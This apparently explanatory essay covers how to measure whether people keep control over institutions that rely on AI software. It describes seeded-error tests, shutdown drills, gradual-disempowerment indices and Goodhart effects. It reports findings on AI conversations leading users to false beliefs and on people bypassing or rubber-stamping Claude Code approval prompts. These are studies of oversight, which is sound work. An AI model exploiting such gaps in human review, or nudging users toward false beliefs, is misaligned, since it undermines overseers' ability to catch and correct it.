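Prediction tests don't depend on people's opinions of themselves. The forum post contrasts an artist who can realise a particular vision with someone who prompts an AI image generator and picks from whatever it produces. A pianist knows what each key will do, and a commenter says a piano gives a musician a great deal of power.

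An office could show staff 200 applications and ask them to predict the software's decisions. The score needs a baseline, because if the software approves 90% of applications, someone who always predicts approval will be right 90% of the time. A fairer score is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

Staff who predict 95% of the decisions correctly would score 0.5, halfway between a blind guess and perfect prediction.

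People can predict a system that they can't control. An Australian aged-care assessor who had memorised the algorithm's rules could predict every funding level and still be unable to change one. Unpredictable software can also be useful, since nobody would pay for a medical adviser whose every answer they already knew. A better test than whether managers can predict every decision is therefore whether they can predict the effects of a policy change and which mistakes the system will never make.

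Self-reports are easy to collect, but people may be happy with an arrangement that reduces their control. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

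In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were well below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, partly because the classifier often identified these cases by the users' regret. But ratings were above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People with a false belief don't know it is false, so a satisfaction survey would be least useful for finding them.

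These ratings measure satisfaction rather than a sense of control, so they are only indirect evidence about self-reports. Research on economic preferences gives more reason for caution about self-reports. *Reassessing Qualitative Self-Assessments and Experimental Validation* compared how more than 13,000 people described their own preferences with the choices they made when those choices had real consequences, and found only a weak correlation.

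### Two agencies with the same unreviewed share

Suppose two agencies each handle 20,000 applications a month, and software decides 90% of them without human review. Staff at each agency later check a random sample of the software's decisions. An auditor adds 100 deliberate errors to each sample, runs an unannounced shutdown drill, and tracks what happens when ministers ask for a policy change.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
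|---|---|---|
| Unreviewed share | 90% | 90% |
| Seeded errors caught in the samples | 82 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Shutdown drill | Stopped in ten minutes; staff handled all urgent cases for three days | Nobody on duty could stop the software |
| Policy change requested by ministers | In force after three weeks; 97 of 100 test cases came out as intended | Not in force after a year |
| Pattern | Delegation | Loss of control |

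People at Agency A don't see most decisions before they take effect, but they can find faults, stop the software and change what it does. People at Agency B can't reliably do any of these things. The share of decisions that take effect without human review doesn't distinguish the two agencies.

Agency B may still make better decisions for now. If its software is wrong in 1% of unreviewed cases and Agency A's in 3%, Agency B decides 180 of these applications wrongly each month and Agency A 540. Agency B's applicants are better off until the software develops a fault or the law changes, because nobody at the agency can then respond. The auditor should also ask who else could change the results, because if the supplier can, control has moved to the supplier.

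Most institutions would pass some of the tests and fail others, and the combination helps locate the problem. If staff catch errors but can't get them corrected, the rules have probably taken away their authority, as in Australian aged care. If ministers can change the policy but staff catch few errors, ministers can steer the agency without knowing whether it is doing what they asked. An agency that passes everything except the shutdown drill may have no visible problem until its software fails.

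For the policy test, ministers should request a change that would not otherwise happen. If the supplier had already planned the change, the auditor cannot tell from the result whether ministers have any influence. The auditor should also write down in advance which test cases should come out differently.

### Attempts to measure whole societies

Kulveit and colleagues propose metrics for tracking the loss of human influence across a whole society. Their economic metrics include AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Their cultural metrics include the share of widely consumed content that AI creates and how common close relationships between people and AI are. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a sign of whether people can still understand it, and how effectively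 traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes.

The paper proposes these indicators but supplies no data for them. Most of them measure AI use, so they face the same objection as the share of code AI writes. Legislation can also become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI. The effectiveness of democratic mechanisms comes closest to measuring control but is the hardest to quantify. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often lack an external reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. The paper lists three priorities for future research: distinguishing AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened, and measuring how well different interventions work.

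*The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much power academia, civil society, the technology sector and government have over one another. For each pair, the index would describe one group's resources, how it uses them, which of the other group's actions it can affect, how much it can change the likelihood of those actions, and what the influence costs each side. The four groups have 12 such relationships, counting each direction separately, so covering all six dimensions would take 72 assessments.

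The index has no values yet. Kim and colleagues want panels of experts to choose its indicators over several rounds of anonymous questionnaires and feedback. They also define power as a relationship between human actors. The index could therefore show technology companies gaining power over governments, but it isn't designed to detect both losing power to AI systems.

The public dashboard *Tracking AI Influence* collects metrics of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society, along with news about gradual disempowerment. Having these in one place can make trends easier to follow, but it leaves gaps where nobody has taken measurements. The metrics track AI's influence, so readers still have to work out whether people gained or lost control in each case.

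Sharma and colleagues have data, but only on individuals. They argue that the individual and institutional levels are connected, because teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work reflects human values less well. The conversations they studied can't show whether this is happening in any institution.

### Problems with a single score

Combining the indicators into one number can hide who has influence and over which decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a score for human agency that runs from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence). They note that the score does not specify how influence is distributed among people or which decisions anyone can still contest. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has some influence, or that a few people have a lot and the rest have none.

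A formula can account for how power is distributed. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals, and combines people's power in a way meant to encourage a fair distribution among them and over time. But it doesn't investigate people's ability to affect one another's power, and much of a minister's or manager's job is affecting other people's power.

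Averages can also hide a failed safeguard. Suppose an agency scores 0.9 each for catching errors, unaided skill, fallback coverage and policy changes, but 0 for stopping the software. Its average is 0.72, so it ranks above an agency that scores 0.7 on all five, even though it can't stop its software.

Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root would give the first agency 0, which seems better. But if it scored 0.1 instead of 0 for stopping the software, its overall score would rise to a middling 0.58, even though it would still have almost no way to stop a fault. Anthropic similarly warns that most of the AI agent actions in its own data are low-risk, but the averages can obscure a small number of riskier deployments.

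An agency's ranking can also depend on how the indicators are weighted. Suppose one agency scores 80 for catching errors and 40 for fallback coverage, while another scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, both get 60. If catching errors gets 60% of the weight, the first agency leads by 64 to 58, but if it gets 40%, the second leads by 62 to 56. A handbook on composite indices that Kim and colleagues follow recommends testing how much such choices affect the result. This would show whether the ranking depends on the weights, but not which weights are right.

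Researchers often have no baseline. An agency that takes three weeks to change a policy may seem slow, even if it took six months when it used paper files. Without earlier measurements, researchers have to assume how fast control is eroding. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models how long institutions have before their loss of capacity becomes irreversible. It assumes that capacity erodes by 8% a year, which on its own would halve it in about eight years. The paper also tries rates from 3%, which would halve capacity in about 23 years, to 15%, which would halve it in about four.

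The evidence for the 8% is also weak. According to the paper, one study it cites in support found that people who relied on AI lost 10–15% of their skill per month, which would add up to more than 70% in a year if it continued. A government can use the model to see how different rates of erosion would play out, but not to estimate how many years it has left.

### What happens when a measure becomes a target

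According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers override 150 recommendations, correcting 100 errors and introducing 50 new ones. They miss the other 100 errors, so 150 decisions are wrong after review.

A manager worried about rubber-stamping then tells the reviewers to override 5% of cases. They now need 500 overrides, 350 more than they have good reason to make. If they choose the extra 350 at random, they will catch about four more errors and overturn about 346 correct decisions. Wrong decisions will rise from 150 to about 492, more than twice as many as with no review.

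| | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 150 | 500 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | About 104 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 50 | About 396 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 150 | About 492 |

In an office where decisions involve more than a yes or no, reviewers might instead meet the target by making trivial changes, such as moving a payment's start date by a day. These changes would do less harm, but the override rate would still be useless as a sign of human control.

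People can game better measures too. A manager with a target for the catch rate can plant errors that are easy to catch, and one with a target for shutdown drills can schedule the drills on quiet days. Having an outsider design the tests and change them often helps, as does pairing measures that are hard to improve together by cheating, such as the catch rate and the false-override rate.

### Minimum conditions

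An institution can be assessed against a list of conditions instead of given a single score. It must meet every condition, so a good result on one can't make up for failing another. The minimum levels of human participation that RAND researchers recommend for high-stakes decisions are an example. An agency that decides benefit claims might adopt the following conditions, although the right numbers would depend on how much harm its mistakes can do.

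| Condition | Minimum | Response to a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers correct serious seeded errors in time | 70% | Pause the kinds of automatic refusal where they miss most |
| Staff can handle urgent cases without the software | All of them for three days | Add no new automation until enough staff pass the drill |
| The duty manager can stop the software | Within 30 minutes | Fix the fault and repeat the drill within a week |
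| A policy change takes effect as ministers intended | Within 60 days | Don't renew the supplier's contract until it does |

The main disadvantage is that test results vary by chance. If an agency meets all four conditions but has a 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one test in each round and a 56% chance over four rounds. If the auditor counts a breach only after two failures in a row on the same test, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 1% per round, but the auditor will miss more real problems. An agency that falls short on one condition and fails that test 80% of the time would fail it twice in a row only 64% of the time.

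Minimum conditions also give an institution no reason to exceed them, and they don't help a government compare 200 agencies quickly. An index can help with that, especially if it covers one well-defined thing. American competition authorities use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration to help assess mergers. It works partly because market shares are all in the same unit, whereas catch rates and exit times are in different units. A government that wants an overall score could use it to decide which agencies to inspect first, while still requiring every agency to meet each condition.

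### Which indicators move first

Changes in rules, permissions and contracts usually come first, since an institution has to make them before software can act alone. The unreviewed share rises next. Hours of unaided practice and the number of trainees can fall soon after, followed by unaided skill and fallback coverage as experienced staff leave. Appeals, compensation and public scandals tend to come last. The order can vary, for instance if a firm stops hiring trainees early because it expects to buy software.

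The forum post *I started with a workplace question* suggests that people's dependence on AI for their own thinking may be another early sign. It leaves to further research the question of when such individual effects add up to a loss of institutional influence. Early signs produce more false alarms, because many changes in rules and staffing do no harm. An early sign is therefore a better reason to test an institution than to penalise it.

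For most indicators, the trend is more informative than the level. A catch rate of 75% might be better than people managed before they had the software, but a fall from 90% to 75% in two years on equally difficult tests is a bad sign even if 75% is still better than before. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn that people might not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority. They suggest following the same systems over time and using methods similar to forecasting.

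A trend can also tell an institution when to act. If it needs time to recover, it has to start before it reaches the minimum:

$$\text{warning level} = \text{minimum} + \text{yearly fall} \times \text{years needed to recover}$$

If the minimum catch rate is 70%, the rate is falling by six percentage points a year, and retraining reviewers takes 18 months, the agency should start retraining when the rate reaches 79%. It should start sooner if the decline is accelerating.

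Trends can mislead when the people or cases being measured change. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 and found that conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment became more common. They couldn't identify the cause. More vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. People may also have rated fewer simple failures as the models improved, which would make the other conversations a larger share of the total. An agency can avoid much of this problem by repeating the same kind of test on comparable cases.

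Some decisions are too rare and too dangerous to monitor through trends. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm instead of following procedure and reporting an attack. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alarm. An institution can't wait for several years of such cases to see whether its officers are becoming less willing to doubt the computer, so it needs a strict minimum standard and realistic exercises from the start.

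### Who should measure, and what a breach should trigger

An institution should collect the routine data because it holds most of the records. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, so an independent auditor should design the tests, draw the samples and publish the results. Kim and colleagues similarly want experts from academia, industry, government and civil society to update their index regularly, ideally as part of an established project with a reputation for reliable data. Such a panel seems suitable for comparing whole sectors, but it can't run an unannounced drill at a benefits office. A body with a legal right of access, such as a national audit office, would have to do that.

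The institution should agree on the response to each breach in advance and name the person who must carry it out. Otherwise, the managers who chose the software will decide whether its failure matters. Switching the software off shouldn't be the automatic response, because an agency that fails its fallback test is the one whose clients would suffer most from a sudden shutdown. The agency could instead stop giving the software new tasks, restore human decisions for a small group of urgent cases, and add more cases as staff become qualified.

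A low catch rate creates a similar difficulty. It means people approve wrong decisions, so the obvious response of requiring their approval for more decisions may not help.

### When mandatory approval makes oversight worse

In August 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code on most subscription plans so that, by default, an automated check screens each action instead of the user approving it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, whereas the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

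Harmless approval requests seem to make people worse at noticing dangerous ones. People also avoid the requests. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed approvals or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with approvals bypassed. Requiring approval for every action can therefore lead people to check less than requiring it only for a few important ones.

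The 13.6% may not be typical. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a mistake. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents work for longer, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

People do seem to pay attention to some requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out an action. They may think harder about plans because plans concern what they want, but plans may also need changing more often. Rejection rates can't show which explanation is right, for the same reason that override rates can't. Anthropic could test this by seeding errors in plans as well as in commands.

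Suppose an official has to approve 400 actions a day, ten of them dangerous, and catches 5% of the dangerous ones, or one every two days. If software instead picked out 40 actions that included eight of the ten, and the official had time to catch half of those eight, they would stop four a day. But the official would never see the two dangerous actions the software missed, and whoever designed the filter would have agenda control over what people review. The agency would therefore also have to test the filter by having staff examine a random sample of the 360 actions it let through.
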